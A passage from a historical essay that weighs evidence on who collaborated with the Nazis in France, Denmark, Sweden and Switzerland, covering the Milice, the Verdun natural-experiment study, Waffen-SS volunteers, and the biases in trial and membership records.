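Jankowski was more sceptical of defendants who claimed patriotic motives than of those who pleaded fear. A few surviving volunteers of the LVF and the Waffen-SS blamed Pétain for telling them they carried part of France's military honour, and Jankowski found their similar wording suspicious. But a plea of fear could also be a formula defendants learned from one another or from their lawyers. If historians discount both kinds of plea, the share of convinced believers remains unknown.

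His figures for the resisters are more reliable because they concern jobs and convictions. Of 298 people arrested in Marseille for agitation against Vichy or the Germans between July 1940 and December 1941, 16 were unemployed. Of 313 political internees in Provence, only eight were unemployed, five of them housewives, and nine had a criminal record. He warns that Vichy preferred to arrest communists, which helps explain why so many of the internees were workers. Some internees had done very little, such as a cleaning woman who was interned for a month after calling Hitler evil.

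The 298 arrests in Marseille all took place more than a year before the compulsory labour draft (STO) began. People who opposed the Germans in 1940 or 1941 had no draft to escape, and Germany was winning, so they were probably more politically committed than the young men who fled to the hills in 1943. Many of the collaborators in the trial files joined in 1943 or 1944. Comparing early resisters with late collaborators makes the two sides look more different than comparing people who joined in the same year would.

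### The Milice around Toulouse

The master's thesis *Le Service d'ordre légionnaire et la Milice de Toulouse-Pyrénées* (Berrardelli, 2024) provides a test outside Marseille, using the same kind of trial files to study the Milice in nine departments of south-western France. It also covers the Milice's predecessor, the SOL, which younger and more authoritarian members of Pétain's veterans' legion formed in early 1942.

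Berrardelli found a motive for 626 of 1,560 people who joined the Milice between February 1943 and August 1944. Of these, 194 (31 per cent) joined to avoid the STO, which is very close to the estimate for Marseille. Self-interest of all kinds, including avoiding the STO, accounted for 39 per cent, the influence of relatives and other people for 30 per cent, and political ideals for 23 per cent. This agreement between the two studies on the STO suggests that Marseille was not exceptional in this respect. However, both historians relied on what defendants said, so the agreement does not remove the doubt about those statements.

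About 15 per cent of the new *miliciens* had no job, compared with under 3 per cent of the Provence internees. The two groups differed in age and region, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Jankowski's contrast. The rules of the labour draft may explain part of the gap. Berrardelli writes that officials sorted men by occupation into seven categories and put everyone else into an eighth, whose members were generally bound for Germany. A man without a recognised occupation therefore had more reason than an employed neighbour to seek protection from the draft, whatever his character or politics.

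Joining the Milice did not reliably protect men from the STO, the compulsory labour service. The authorities allowed the region's Milice to exempt 180 men born between 1920 and 1922 if they joined its armed branch at Vichy. Berrardelli traced 72 of them and found that 33 had gone to Vichy, while 14 had ended up in Germany. Milice leaders used the STO to get rid of members who refused to go to Vichy or seemed half-hearted.

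Other results are harder to reconcile with Jankowski's description of the collaborator as "the quintessential loner". Berrardelli found that 653 of the 2,801 identified *miliciens*, nearly a quarter, had at least one relative in the movement. They came from 265 families. Farmers were the largest known occupational group among the new recruits, at 18 per cent. Only about ten people had joined to escape a prison sentence. Of 118 members of the SOL or the Milice whose earlier politics are known, about nine in ten came from the right, most of them from the conservative Parti social français. Jankowski had thought that earlier attachments made no difference to collaborators.

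These figures are also limited because the court archives identify only 50 to 60 per cent of the members with certainty, and few defendants volunteered information about their political past. Family membership does not always mean shared conviction. Fathers often enrolled their wives and children, partly because the Milice funded its branches according to their size, though a man who enrolled his whole family was hardly without ties.

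### An unusual city and a late generation

Few French cities had Marseille's combination of a large port, powerful gangsters and political bosses who traded jobs for loyalty. The New York Review of Books objects that the book deals with a form of collaboration "more picturesque than decisive" and mostly leaves out the city's business leaders. The book estimates that about 1 per cent of the population worked actively with the Germans. About half of the city's building contractors also worked for them under duress, which the book treats as a milder form of collaboration. If it had given the contractors as much attention as the gunmen and drifters, its collaborators would have looked more respectable, as the Danish ones do when convicted businessmen are included.

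The evidence from other French regions is less uniform. Jankowski cites studies of the Nord, the Somme, the Var and the Côte-d'Or that found varying mixtures of workers, lower-middle-class people and the unemployed among collaborators. In Ille-et-Vilaine, in Brittany, shopkeepers were numerous among both collaborators and resisters. He concludes that class does not separate the two groups, which contradicts Sartre's claim that most collaborators were bourgeois.

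The date of joining matters more. The STO became law in February 1943, two weeks after the German surrender at Stalingrad, so anyone who joined a movement to escape it joined late. In the nine departments around Toulouse, 67 per cent of SOL members with a known motive had joined for political ideals, against 23 per cent of the later recruits to the Milice. Joseph Darnand led both organisations, which were founded only about a year apart. The change resembles the one in Sabiani's party, which drifters and frightened conscripts joined after the Germans arrived. Jankowski's portrait of the collaborator as a person without attachments or convictions fits many of these late recruits, but it poorly describes the people who built the organisations.

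## France: an intelligence list of about 95,000 collaborators

French military intelligence drew up a list of collaborators in 1944 and 1945. It covers the whole country but contains very little about each person compared with the Marseille trial files, which cover several hundred people in one unusual city. The economists Julia Cagé, Anna Dagorret, Pauline Grosjean and Saumitra Jha matched the names to France's nearly 35,000 municipalities, its smallest units of local government. *Heroes and Villains* (2023), their paper, reports that places whose soldiers had fought under Pétain at Verdun in 1916 later produced about 7 per cent more collaborators per head than similar places. The economists think this was because veterans of Verdun, who were among the most respected people in their communities, made collaboration seem honourable.

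### A list of suspects

The fullest description of the list is in a December 2020 version of the study, by Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues. They credit the 2,106-page list to Colonel Paul Paillole, the head of French army intelligence. Paillole had worked in Vichy's counter-intelligence service until the Germans occupied southern France in late 1942. He then joined the Free French in Africa while still running agents inside collaborationist organisations. A raid in 1943 captured six collaborators and a membership file of the PPF. According to its opening lines, the list was meant to name suspect or doubtful people whom the authorities should investigate thoroughly. Like the Dutch archive, it therefore records people who were under suspicion, whether or not they were guilty.

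The French secret services drew on newspapers, agents' reports, interrogations and captured papers, including the LVF's files on applicants as well as members, according to *Germans, auxiliaries and collaborators*, a page about their archives on the French government site Chemins de mémoire. A list drawn from such material can include people whom the Germans turned down, but it over-represents the organisations whose papers the services captured.

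The list seems to cover some groups better than others. The largest group is the Rassemblement National Populaire (RNP), the party Marcel Déat founded in 1941. Its 17,968 names are 60 to 90 per cent of the membership historians have estimated. The PPF's 9,403 names are only about a fifth of its estimated 40,000 to 50,000 members, so the list probably misses most people like Sabiani's followers. The list also includes 15,404 members of the Milice and 5,274 people who worked for the Gestapo. Only 1,550 people are listed as economic collaborators, evidently the most serious cases, and 95 per cent of them belonged to no other group on the list. As in Norway, the people who profited from the Germans were mostly not the people who joined their cause.

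French historians doubt that the list is sound enough for statistical work. Gelman (2024), a statistician, sets out their objections in *Heroes and villains*. Paillole left his post at the end of 1944, and the historians see no sign that the document came from him. They also say it was never declassified or archived, whereas the economists say it was declassified in 2015. The list disappeared after the war, resurfaced in 1997 as possible evidence for Maurice Papon's trial, and disappeared again. Lormier's *Les 100000 collabos* (2017) later introduced it to the general public.

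The total also differs between versions of the study. A May 2020 version lists 97,242 collaborators. The December version has 95,314 entries, some of them for families, covering at least 95,943 people. The appendix to the published *Heroes and Villains* describes the 1,550 economic collaborators as 1.62 per cent of the total. That implies about 95,700 people, or roughly 24 in every 10,000 inhabitants of France, which agrees with the December count.

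### Facts about individuals

Every entry has a name and an address, and almost 80 per cent specify the kind of collaboration. Some also give a date and place of birth or an occupation, but the economists did not analyse the occupations. They had a date of birth for 29 per cent of the people and could work out the sex of 76 per cent. They used this information to compare municipalities, not to describe the collaborators.

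One of the economists' figures does bear on social ties. They estimate that 14.7 per cent of the people on the list lived outside the municipality where they were born, compared with 16.4 per cent of the population in the 1931 census. The representation ratio is 0.9, so the collaborators were apparently no more uprooted than other people. The estimate assumes that anyone with only one recorded place still lived where they were born, which the economists checked against military records for a sample from two departments. Living in one's birthplace is a crude measure of integration, since a person can be friendless in their native village. Still, if the list had consisted mainly of drifters, the share living outside their birthplace should have been higher.

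### How Verdun became a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, researchers compare groups of people formed by chance. Here, chance determined when each regiment went to Verdun.

In 1914 most French infantry regiments recruited from a particular district, so the economists could match each municipality with one or more regiments. The Germans attacked Verdun on 21 February 1916, and Pétain took command five days later. Under his *Noria* system, regiments fought for a few days, rested away from the front and then returned. The commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, chose which regiments to send according to the needs of the moment, and Pétain had no say. On 1 May Joffre's command promoted Pétain away from the battlefield, and other generals continued the battle until December. Of the army's 173 line regiments, 92 (53 per cent) served at Verdun under Pétain, and another 60 served there only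 after he left.

Before the war, the home municipalities of regiments that served under Pétain largely resembled other municipalities, as expected if chance decided which regiments served under him. In the 1914 election, the right's share of the vote differed by 0.6 percentage points between exposed municipalities and others in the same department, and the left's by 1.0, differences that could easily have arisen by chance. Their populations were similar, as were the shares of their men who died in the war. One difference relevant to the marginality thesis is that in 1872 the unemployed made up about three percentage points more of the population in the main towns of exposed districts than in others. But the economists compared dozens of characteristics, so a few such differences would be likely by chance.

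They then compared collaborators per head in exposed and unexposed municipalities of the same department, adjusting for population in 1911 and votes in 1914. The exposed municipalities had about 7 per cent more collaborators per head. When the comparison was limited to municipalities within about 20 kilometres of a boundary between recruiting districts, the difference was about 10 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

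### Other battles and other generals

If collaboration rose because of the prestige Pétain shared with his soldiers at Verdun, other battles and generals should not have had the same effect. The economists found no clear increase in collaboration in places whose regiments had reached Verdun after Pétain left, fought on the Marne in 1914 or the Somme in 1916, or served under Pétain before Verdun. They also found no clear increase where regiments had served under Ferdinand Foch, another celebrated marshal, who died in 1929.

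Some of these tests are stronger than others. The comparison with later arrivals at Verdun is direct, because the 7 per cent figure is the gap between places whose regiments served there under Pétain and those whose regiments served there under other generals. The estimate for the Somme is about −1 per cent and is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as 7 per cent. The estimate for Foch is 3.5 per cent, plus or minus about 14 percentage points, so service under Foch could have had a larger effect than service under Pétain at Verdun.

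The economists also report that the Verdun effect was similar for every kind of collaboration. In the December 2020 version, it lies between 5 and 7.4 per cent for each of twelve categories, including the RNP, the Milice, the Gestapo and economic collaborators. This uniformity may owe something to the way they measured collaboration. Many municipalities had no collaborators on the list, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one to both numbers:

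measure = log [(collaborators + 1) ÷ (population in 1936 + 1)]

If the population of a village with no collaborators falls from 400 to 380, the measure rises by about 5 per cent. Between 1911 and 1936, the exposed municipalities lost about 5 per cent more of their population than others in the same department, possibly by chance. That difference alone would produce an apparent effect of about 5 per cent for an organisation with hardly any members. The reported effect for one very small group, the Friends of the Marshal, is 5.3 per cent. At least 95 per cent of municipalities had no economic collaborators, so the 5.9 per cent effect for that category is also weak evidence.

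The results by age and sex have the same weakness. The economists found a similar effect for men who had been old enough to fight in 1916, for women, and for people born after 1914, and concluded that the veterans had influenced those around them. But they divided the people with a known date of birth among eight groups, so most municipalities must have had nobody in most groups.

The evidence for the overall effect is stronger. When the economists used the number of collaborators instead and adjusted for the 1936 population, the exposed municipalities still had more collaborators. They also found increases of 6 to 7 per cent using names from American intelligence and a separate list of LVF volunteers, although even more municipalities have no collaborators on these lists.

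### Mixed regiments and missing names

The historians' most serious objection is that by 1916 the regiments were no longer local. Their example is Châteauroux, in central France, the home of the 90th infantry regiment. Of the local infantrymen who turned twenty in 1914 and had died by the end of 1916, only 10 per cent were serving in the 90th when they died, and about as many were serving in each of several other regiments. This age group may overstate the mixing, since men one to three years older were already in barracks when the war began. Even so, many men from an "exposed" town may never have served under Pétain at Verdun, while some men from towns not counted as exposed did.

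The economists replied that mixing would make them underestimate the true effect. Gelman accepts that this holds on average if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration, but points out that a weaker signal is also easier to confuse with chance and with other differences between regions. The municipalities belonged to only 158 recruiting districts, and those in the same district shared regiments, so the experiment is much smaller than 35,000 municipalities would suggest. The economists' margins of error account for this grouping, but not for any other regional difference that happened to follow the district boundaries.

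Gelman also worries about who is missing from the list. It has an average of only 2.42 names per municipality, presumably a small fraction of the actual collaborators. If informers were slightly more thorough in the exposed districts, more collaborators would appear on the list there even if the true numbers were equal.

### Votes before the occupation

Election results provide a check that does not depend on the intelligence list. The exposed municipalities had voted like the others in 1914 but gave the left an 11 per cent smaller share of the vote by 1919. In 1924 the Communist-led list's share was about 9 per cent smaller there. In 1932 the share of the Fédération républicaine, a conservative party, was almost 19 per cent larger there. In 1936 the Francistes, an openly fascist party, won a share 2.6 per cent larger than elsewhere, but this meant very few votes because they had only 1.4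 per cent nationally.

On 30 April 1936, between the two rounds of that year's election, Pétain gave a front-page interview in *Le Journal* in which he attacked communism and praised the Croix de Feu, a right-wing veterans' league. The Socialists gained votes in the second round wherever they were still standing, as other parties' candidates withdrew, but they gained between 6 and 9 percentage points less in the exposed municipalities. The Alliance Démocratique, a centre-right party, gained about 7 points more there. Slow economic or social change is unlikely to explain a gap that opened within a week, though the gap could still partly reflect which candidates withdrew in which constituencies.

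The voting results suggest that these places were moving to the right well before the Germans arrived. Some of their later collaborators may therefore have been acting in line with opinions that were becoming more common around them, the opposite of Sartre's picture of people their own society had failed to absorb.

### Respected men as recruiters

Veterans had the means to influence their neighbours. About 3 million of France's 6.4 million veterans joined an association between the wars, and the Croix de Feu, at first open only to decorated soldiers, grew to about 600,000 members. Other associations leaned to the left. In August 1940 the Vichy government merged them all into a single Legion, which swore allegiance to Pétain. Xavier Vallat, the minister responsible, wanted groups in even the smallest villages to make sure people followed the advice of "their leader of Verdun". The SOL and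 the Milice grew out of this Legion, so people could encounter a collaborationist organisation through veterans their whole village honoured on Armistice Day.

Joseph Darnand, who led both the SOL and the Milice, was such a man. His regiment served at Verdun under Pétain, who personally awarded him a medal in 1918, and he joined the Legion of Honour in 1925. He was active in veterans' organisations, won more decorations fighting the Germans in 1940 and escaped from a prisoner-of-war camp. As late as 1943 he approached the Resistance. He ended the war in the uniform of the Waffen-SS, and the French executed him. Two days before his death he wrote to de Gaulle that his men's only mistake had been loyalty to "a great soldier". Darnand's politics were already extreme before the war, when he belonged to the Cagoule, a violent anti-communist network. But he had more public honour and more comrades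 than most Frenchmen, so the theory that collaborators were isolated outsiders does not explain him.

Veterans' ties could also lead to resistance. De Gaulle himself had served under Pétain at Verdun. According to Cagé and colleagues, municipalities whose regiments had done so produced 8 per cent fewer civilian fighters for the maquis in 1943 and 1944, but more soldiers who followed de Gaulle and more members of the intelligence and escape networks that helped the Allies earlier in the war. This mixed pattern suggests that organising skills gained in wartime service, an explanation the economists had considered, may have played some part.

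If their explanation is right, collaboration in these places spread through trusted people and established associations. As in Norway, that would count against the idea that recruits were isolated. But the evidence is indirect, because the list does not identify veterans and nobody recorded who persuaded whom.

### From municipalities back to individuals

Differences between municipalities also cannot show which of their inhabitants collaborated. Suppose that a decorated veteran in one town praised Pétain's policy and the local Milice gained two recruits as a result. The town's total would be the same whether the recruits were the veteran's son and the treasurer of the football club, or two unemployed men with no friends who joined only because a respected neighbour had made the Milice acceptable.

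The effect is also small. Whether a municipality's regiments served under Pétain at Verdun explains less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in the economists' measure of collaboration. At the national rate, a town of 10,000 people would have about 24 names on the list, and a 7 per cent increase would raise that to about 26. The other 24 people would have been on the list whichever general had commanded the town's regiment, and the comparison gives no evidence of whether they were respected in their communities or outcasts.

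## Officers from neutral countries in the Waffen-SS

SS personnel files are far more detailed than the French intelligence list, which gives little more than a name and an address for most people. The historian Martin Gutmann used these files to study Swiss, Swedish and Danish men who volunteered for the Waffen-SS. Most of them were well educated, came from middle- or upper-class families and had firm political views before they enlisted. His findings fit the marginality thesis less well than those of any other study of collaborators. But most of the men he studied in detail were officers, who are not a representative sample of an army.

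### The "myth of the volunteers"

In *Debunking the Myth of the Volunteers*, Gutmann (2013) describes the myth as the belief that foreign SS men were lower-class outsiders with criminal tendencies or unstable minds. He grew up hearing a version of it from his grandfathers, one of whom served in the Swedish military during the war and the other in the Swiss. Both told him about the few "mentally deranged traitors" who had helped the Germans (HistoryExtra, *Swiss, Swedish and Danish men who volunteered for the Waffen-SS*, 2014).

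The belief that collaborators were misfits was as convenient in these countries as in Gaullist France. In her *Review of Martin Gutmann, 'Building a Nazi Europe'*, Roche (2020) calls the portraits of volunteers as crazed criminals and misfits "exculpatory national caricatures". After the war Denmark executed or imprisoned its volunteers, Switzerland stripped its own of citizenship and Sweden mostly left them alone, but all three countries tried to deny that the men mattered to the nation's history.

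Denmark had a further reason to regard its Waffen-SS volunteers as aberrations. In October 1943 Danes helped almost 7,000 Jews escape to Sweden, and later writers credited the rescue to a democratic national character incompatible with antisemitism. Christensen, Poulsen and Smith (2003), in *The Danish Volunteers in the Waffen SS and their Contribution to the Holocaust*, object that any such theory must also explain the 6,000 Danes who served in the Waffen-SS and contributed to the Nazi war of extermination. For anyone who believed in this national character, the easiest explanation was that the volunteers were not normal Danes.

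Gutmann thinks that scholars have repeated the myth to some extent. He discusses George Stein's history of the Waffen-SS and the work of Mark Gingerich, Kenneth Estes and Rolf-Dieter Müller on Germany's foreign volunteers. He also criticises two portraits of individual officers, one by the Swiss writer Linus Reichlin and the other by Christensen and his co-authors. He considers Søren Schou's 1981 book on the Danish volunteers a notable exception, though it lacked good sources.

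### A hundred biographies

Gutmann drew on nineteen archives in seven countries to build a spreadsheet with detailed biographies of 100 men and incomplete information on about 200 more. His main source was the SS officers' personnel files in Berlin, which he supplemented with Swedish security police files, Swiss government and court records, and private papers that included letters and school reports. He counted men from Liechtenstein as Swiss, as the SS and the Swiss government had done.

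Roche notes that the hundred were the "most influential and high-ranking" volunteers from the three countries. Some had held influential positions in universities, government, industry or the armed forces before they left for Germany. Many had also travelled widely. In 1942 one Dane, Flemming Helweg-Larsen, published a travel book whose title means "With 60 Pesos to South America".

Travel is weaker evidence than education or professional rank that these officers were not social misfits. Gutmann takes it as a sign of a cosmopolitan outlook, but a man who crossed the Atlantic with almost no money may also have had little to keep him at home.

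With few exceptions, the men had wanted a radical reorganisation of Europe before they joined. They feared both Soviet communism and the liberal capitalism of Britain and America, and believed their nations were in racial and demographic decline. Many thought violence was good for individuals and society. They were "at best ambivalent" about the German Nazi party. Gutmann concludes that they brought a fascist outlook with them to Germany instead of acquiring it there from propaganda.

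Franz Riedweg, a Swiss, belonged to the Pan-European student league at the University of Berne and was a devoted follower of Richard Coudenhove-Kalergi, who campaigned between the wars for a union of European states. Riedweg gradually came to favour a fascist version of a united Europe. He rose quickly in the SS to head the Germanische Leitstelle, the office that recruited and indoctrinated volunteers from the peoples the Nazis considered Germanic. In about 1941 the office secretly prepared for Germany to annex Switzerland. It planned to train a Swiss SS force that would list the country's Jews and prepare for a takeover. A Swiss federal court later tried Riedweg with 18 other defendants.

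Knud Børge Martinsen, a Dane, had a more conventional career. His papers include a 1923 school examination, a 1933 document from the Danish army's officer school, and a 1938 document issued by the international commission on non-intervention in the Spanish Civil War. He later commanded the Schalburg Corps. His career contrasts with the lives of the two troubled recruits to the corps whom the psychiatrist Mortensson examined.

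### Neutral Denmark and its recruiters

This section groups Denmark with Sweden and Switzerland, although Germany occupied only Denmark. Denmark was neutral when the Germans invaded, and its government stayed in office and did not join the Allies, unlike the Norwegian and Dutch governments in exile. A Danish volunteer was therefore like a Swedish or Swiss one in that his own country's army was not taking part in the war, a point the historian Nir Arielli made to HistoryExtra. The three nationalities also did similar work in the SS. Gutmann cites a Swedish volunteer, Thorolf Hillblad, who noticed that men from the "neutral" countries stood out among the western Europeans because of their political work.

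Grouping Danes with Swedes and Swiss works less well when comparing the effort it took to join. A Swede or a Swiss had to leave an unoccupied country to enlist in a foreign army, which would have discouraged anyone without a strong motive. In Denmark, the recruiters came to the volunteers. *Forført til landsforræderi*, a study of the first recruitment drive, describes secret sessions with medical boards in Danish cities in the summer of 1940. Frits Clausen, the leader of the Danish Nazi party, had authorised his officials to help, but the volunteers came from inside and outside Nazi circles.

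The recruiters let these men believe they were going to Klagenfurt, in Austria, for a long political course that would prepare them for attractive posts in a Nazi-run society after the war. When they arrived, SS officers asked them to sign up for at least two years of war service. Some signed, but others refused because they felt cheated or learned that Denmark would lose its sovereignty if Germany won. The commanders eventually let those who refused choose between going home and taking a political course with some military training, and most went home. At the end of 1940, 185 of the 300 recruits were under contract and still in the regiment.

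Gutmann calls joining "a profound decision taken only by confident and ambitious individuals" who knew the possible consequences. That description does not fit how these 300 men came to be in Klagenfurt, though it may fit some of those who signed once they knew the truth.

The episode also offers a better test of the marginality thesis than most of the evidence from occupied Europe, because all the men had responded to the same campaign in the same summer, and some then signed while others refused and went home. If the thesis is right, the men who signed should more often have been unemployed, *déclassé* or previously convicted than those who refused. A historian who could trace both groups in Danish records could test this.

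### Promotion as a filter

An army chooses officers for their education and ability, so a study of officers will find educated and able men even if most of the volunteers were neither. Suppose 1,000 men volunteer and 100 of them are well educated. The army makes officers of half the educated men and 2 per cent of the others. It then has 50 educated officers and 18 others, so about three-quarters of its officers are well educated, compared with a tenth of its volunteers. Studying only the most influential officers would probably raise the proportion further.

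Gutmann's sample is also small compared with the volunteer force as a whole. Christensen, Poulsen and Smith (2023), in *Germanic and Western European Volunteers in the Waffen-SS*, put the number of Germanic volunteers at 45,000 to 50,000, about half of them Dutch. Even if all 300 men on whom Gutmann had information had been Danes, they would have made up only 5 per cent of the Danish contingent. In a review of *Building a Nazi Europe*, Gutmann's 2017 book that grew out of this research, the historian Sigurd Sørlie describes its subjects as "a particular category" of western European volunteers.

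The comparison group should be other men who could have become officers, such as classmates or fellow lieutenants who stayed in the Danish, Swedish or Swiss army. Gutmann compares Germanic cadets with Germans on a parallel SS training course, which can show how the foreigners differed from their German colleagues but not from their countrymen at home.

Many of the judgments of these officers' character come from SS superiors and instructors, who were looking for leaders and admired toughness. They were biased in the opposite direction from the postwar psychiatrists. A man whom the SS called forceful in 1942 might have struck a prison doctor in 1946 as cold and immature.

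The curricula vitae in the personnel files are also biased. Applicants to the SS had reason to stress their good families and long-standing political beliefs, just as postwar defendants had reason to play down their politics.

Some of Gutmann's evidence avoids these problems. Neither the school that examined Martinsen in 1923 nor the commission he dealt with in 1938 could have known that he would join the SS. Gutmann also uses a Swiss report of May 1940 on First Lieutenant Wilhelm Knapp. An SS instructor could not easily inflate examination results, military ranks or university places, so the finding on education is more secure than the finding on strong personality.

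Selection also matters less for some versions of the marginality thesis than for others. A few dozen successful men, however Gutmann found them, are enough to refute the claim that only failures and misfits served the Germans by choice. But a hundred of the most senior volunteers provide very little evidence about whether most collaborators were failures.

### The ordinary Danish volunteers

Christensen and his co-authors treat politics as an important motive for ordinary soldiers too. They write that almost all the Germanic volunteers joined of their own free will and that they generally wanted to fight for a Nazi Europe modelled on the Germany of the 1930s. Klüwer describes a more mixed group, in which many of the Danes were Nazis but others enlisted because they wanted adventure, had no work or belonged to the German minority.

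The Danish court figures support both descriptions. Leaving aside the German minority, about 40 per cent of the men convicted as soldiers were Danish Nazis. Christiansen's conviction rates imply that Nazis made up about 2 per cent of the men in the population, so their representation ratio among the soldiers was around 17. Yet most of the soldiers outside the minority had not belonged to the party, and some may have cared little about politics.

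The ordinary soldiers probably came from much lower social backgrounds than Gutmann's officers. Unemployment was common among the convicted Danish Nazis and even more common among the men who belonged to neither the party nor the minority. However, Christiansen's figures include guards and informers, so they may make the soldiers look worse off than they were. Few of the men convicted only of war service had a previous sentence. The typical Danish volunteer was evidently neither a criminal nor from the educated elite.

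The officers and the men under them thus differed more in class than in politics. A high proportion of both groups had committed themselves to fascism before entering German service. Many of the ordinary soldiers had not, and one would expect to find most of the drifters among these.

### Successful men who rejected their country's politics

Gutmann argued in his doctoral dissertation, *Fighting for the Nazi New Order* (2011), that the officers had been "well-integrated into pre-war society". That seems right if integration means schooling, family and a profession, but Sartre was thinking of people who felt they did not belong to the community around them, and a successful man can feel that way too. These officers had come to despise the liberal, parliamentary order under which they had done well. Many regretted that their countries had stayed out of the First World War. Roche suggests that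 some of them might have found a less unsavoury outlet as colonial administrators if they had been citizens of an imperial power.

Riedweg campaigned for European union before joining the SS. He closely matches what Raymond Aron called the integral collaborator, someone who had defected from an earlier cause. Riedweg had broken with a political movement but had not failed at anything.

The volunteers' later conduct suggests that their conviction was real. German superiors often harassed them and refused to treat them as equals. Janz (2026) finds the same pattern among recruits from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, whom the SS courted as "Germanic brothers" and then kept out of command positions. A careerist would have had good reason to lose interest, yet many of the neutral volunteers were still fighting in Berlin in 1945. After the war, many said they had been faithful to an ideal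 National Socialism that the Germans had perverted. This claim conveniently let them disown the crimes of the SS, but a man who only wanted leniency would hardly have kept calling himself a National Socialist.

These officers cannot have been completely alienated from their societies. They considered themselves patriots, and when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, many Swedes, Swiss and Danes who never enlisted also thought the campaign justified. An officer who left for the Eastern Front that summer may have had the sympathy of his family and his regiment. His quarrel was with his country's government and constitution, a much narrower estrangement than Sartre described.

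Volunteering for the SS cannot itself prove political alienation, so the evidence has to predate it, as Riedweg's student politics do. Even then, we would need to know how many of his fellow students moved towards fascism in the same years but stayed in Switzerland. If many did, political alienation would help explain why Riedweg was willing to serve the SS, but something else would have to explain why he went and they did not.

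## What the records distort and what the cases share

The students who shared Franz Riedweg's politics but stayed in Switzerland do not appear in the SS files, so historians cannot compare them with him. Each of the other cases has a similar gap. Some gaps make collaborators look more like misfits than they were, and others leave misfits out, so historians have to work out which way each gap skews the evidence before comparing countries.

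### How people get into a file, or drop out of it

Most of the evidence comes from courts, which did not convict people at random, and this can greatly skew the results. In an invented example, a party has 1,000 members, 100 of whom (10 per cent) had a criminal record before they joined. After the war the courts convict 60 per cent of the members with a record, perhaps because the police already know them, and 20 per cent of the rest. That makes 60 convicts with a record and 180 without, so 25 per cent of the convicts have one. If 10 per cent of the country's other adults also have a record, the party's members are typical in this respect, yet the representation ratio calculated from the court files is 2.5.

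The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to work out how strong the bias would have to be to explain an observed difference. Among the non-Nazi Danes who entered German service in 1944 or 1945 and were later convicted, 32 per cent had an earlier conviction, against at least 12 per cent of Danish townsmen. If the true share among all such recruits was 12 per cent, the courts must have been about three and a half times as likely to convict a man with a record as a man without one. That is impossible if they convicted more than 29 per cent of the men without a record, because the rate for men with a record would then exceed 100 per cent. The courts probably did convict more than 29 per cent, since the law punished the service itself, so much of the difference is likely to be real.

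Who appears in the files also depends on how the offence was defined. Norway, unlike Denmark, punished people for party membership alone, which brought thousands of otherwise inactive women into its statistics.

Deaths and escapes also distort the records. The Norwegian statistics leave out men killed in German service, most of whom were under 25, so they make the collaborators look older as a group than they were. The effect of escapes is harder to predict. Some of the Gestapo's Antwerp helpers disappeared before the courts could question them, and nobody knows whether the best connected or the most desperate found it easiest to escape.

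The share of members who left before the end varied greatly between countries. About 40,000 Danes joined the DNSAP at some point, but only 12,500 were still members at the end. In Germany about 11 million people joined the Nazi party, and the political scientist Jürgen Falter put its membership at the end of the war at almost nine million, according to The National Interest's *The Truth About Hitler's Army*. A list of final members would therefore omit about a fifth of the Germans who had joined and more than two-thirds of the Danes, including a disproportionate number of clerks and shopkeepers.

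Lost papers distort the evidence most when the loss depends on when or why people joined, as it did with the Danish party's earliest lists. Djursaa counted 24 openly Nazi parties founded in Denmark between 1930 and 1945, and most of their membership lists have disappeared. Sartre would have looked for collaborators in such small, quarrelling groups. Wennberg (2016) studied Danes and Norwegians who led tiny pan-Germanic movements in the 1930s and became high-ranking SS men after the invasion. These leaders were political outsiders, but without the lists nobody can tell what sort of people followed them.

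### Motives and comparison groups

Stated motives depend on the audience. The new *miliciens* around Toulouse cited self-interest more often than political ideals, largely in statements to investigators. The German party members whose life stories the sociologist Theodore Abel collected in 1934 were writing for a prize competition. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, used a language model to sort 580 of these accounts by motive. Many writers gave more than one reason for joining. National renewal appeared in 63 per cent of the accounts, social belonging in 53 per cent and economic hardship in only 29 per cent.

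The two groups differ in other ways, since Abel's writers had mostly joined early and the *miliciens* late. But neither set of accounts is a safe guide to why people joined, because defendants had good reason to say they joined out of need, and party members competing for a prize had good reason to say they joined out of conviction.

A poorly matched comparison group can reverse a result even when the records include every member. Bosshart and colleagues asked whether German party members came from farming counties. The share of the workforce in agriculture was 2.3 percentage points higher in members' home counties than in Germany as a whole, but 11 points lower than in the average county, an average that counts a small rural county as much as Berlin. Both figures are correct, but only the first shows whether the typical member came from an unusual place.

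### The German party as a yardstick

The German Nazi party's card files come closest to avoiding these gaps. Officials filled in cards for people as they joined, and two indexes survive, one by surname and one by local branch. Falter estimated that over 90 per cent of those who ever joined appear in at least one. Records for about a million people are lost, because the surname index lacks parts of the alphabet and the branch index lacks much of Vienna, Salzburg and Franconia. Surnames have little to do with class or character, so the missing letters should distort the results less than the missing Danish lists.

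Bosshart and colleagues used an AI model to read 16.3 million card images, covering about 11 million people. Earlier studies had relied on about 50,000. When the economists transcribed 1,000 random cards by hand, 92 per cent of the entries agreed with the model's. They then compared the members with the population recorded in the German censuses.

The German party files are of limited use as a comparison because German citizens who joined their own country's governing party were not collaborating with an occupier. The files are good evidence of how an extreme movement's membership changes as it grows, but only indirect evidence about people who serve a foreign conqueror.

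Early members were overwhelmingly male and more middle-class than the population. Before 1933 they were more likely than other people in their county to work in industry, trade and especially administration and services, and much less likely to work in agriculture. Later recruits were closer to the average. To measure the change, the economists took eight characteristics, including sex, religion and type of work, and calculated for each year:

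distance = √ average of (share among new members − share in the county's population)²

If new members differed from their county by 10 percentage points on every characteristic, the distance would be 10 points. The actual distance was greatest in the later 1920s and smallest in the early 1940s, with a slight rise in 1933 during the general decline.

The economists rescaled the series to run from 0 to 1, so its lowest values mark the smallest gap they observed, not an exact match between recruits and the population. Some of the change may also reflect sex rather than class. Women made up about 8 per cent of the members in an average county in 1933, but 14.5 per cent of everyone who ever joined.

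A party that one in six German adults joined was bound to resemble the population to some extent. If misfits made up 1 per cent of adults, they could have made up at most 6 per cent of its members. The Danish party took in only about 1 per cent of the population over fifteen years, so a group of that size could in principle have filled it. Membership figures alone therefore show that the German party could not have consisted mainly of such a small group, but they do not rule this out for parties in the occupied countries.

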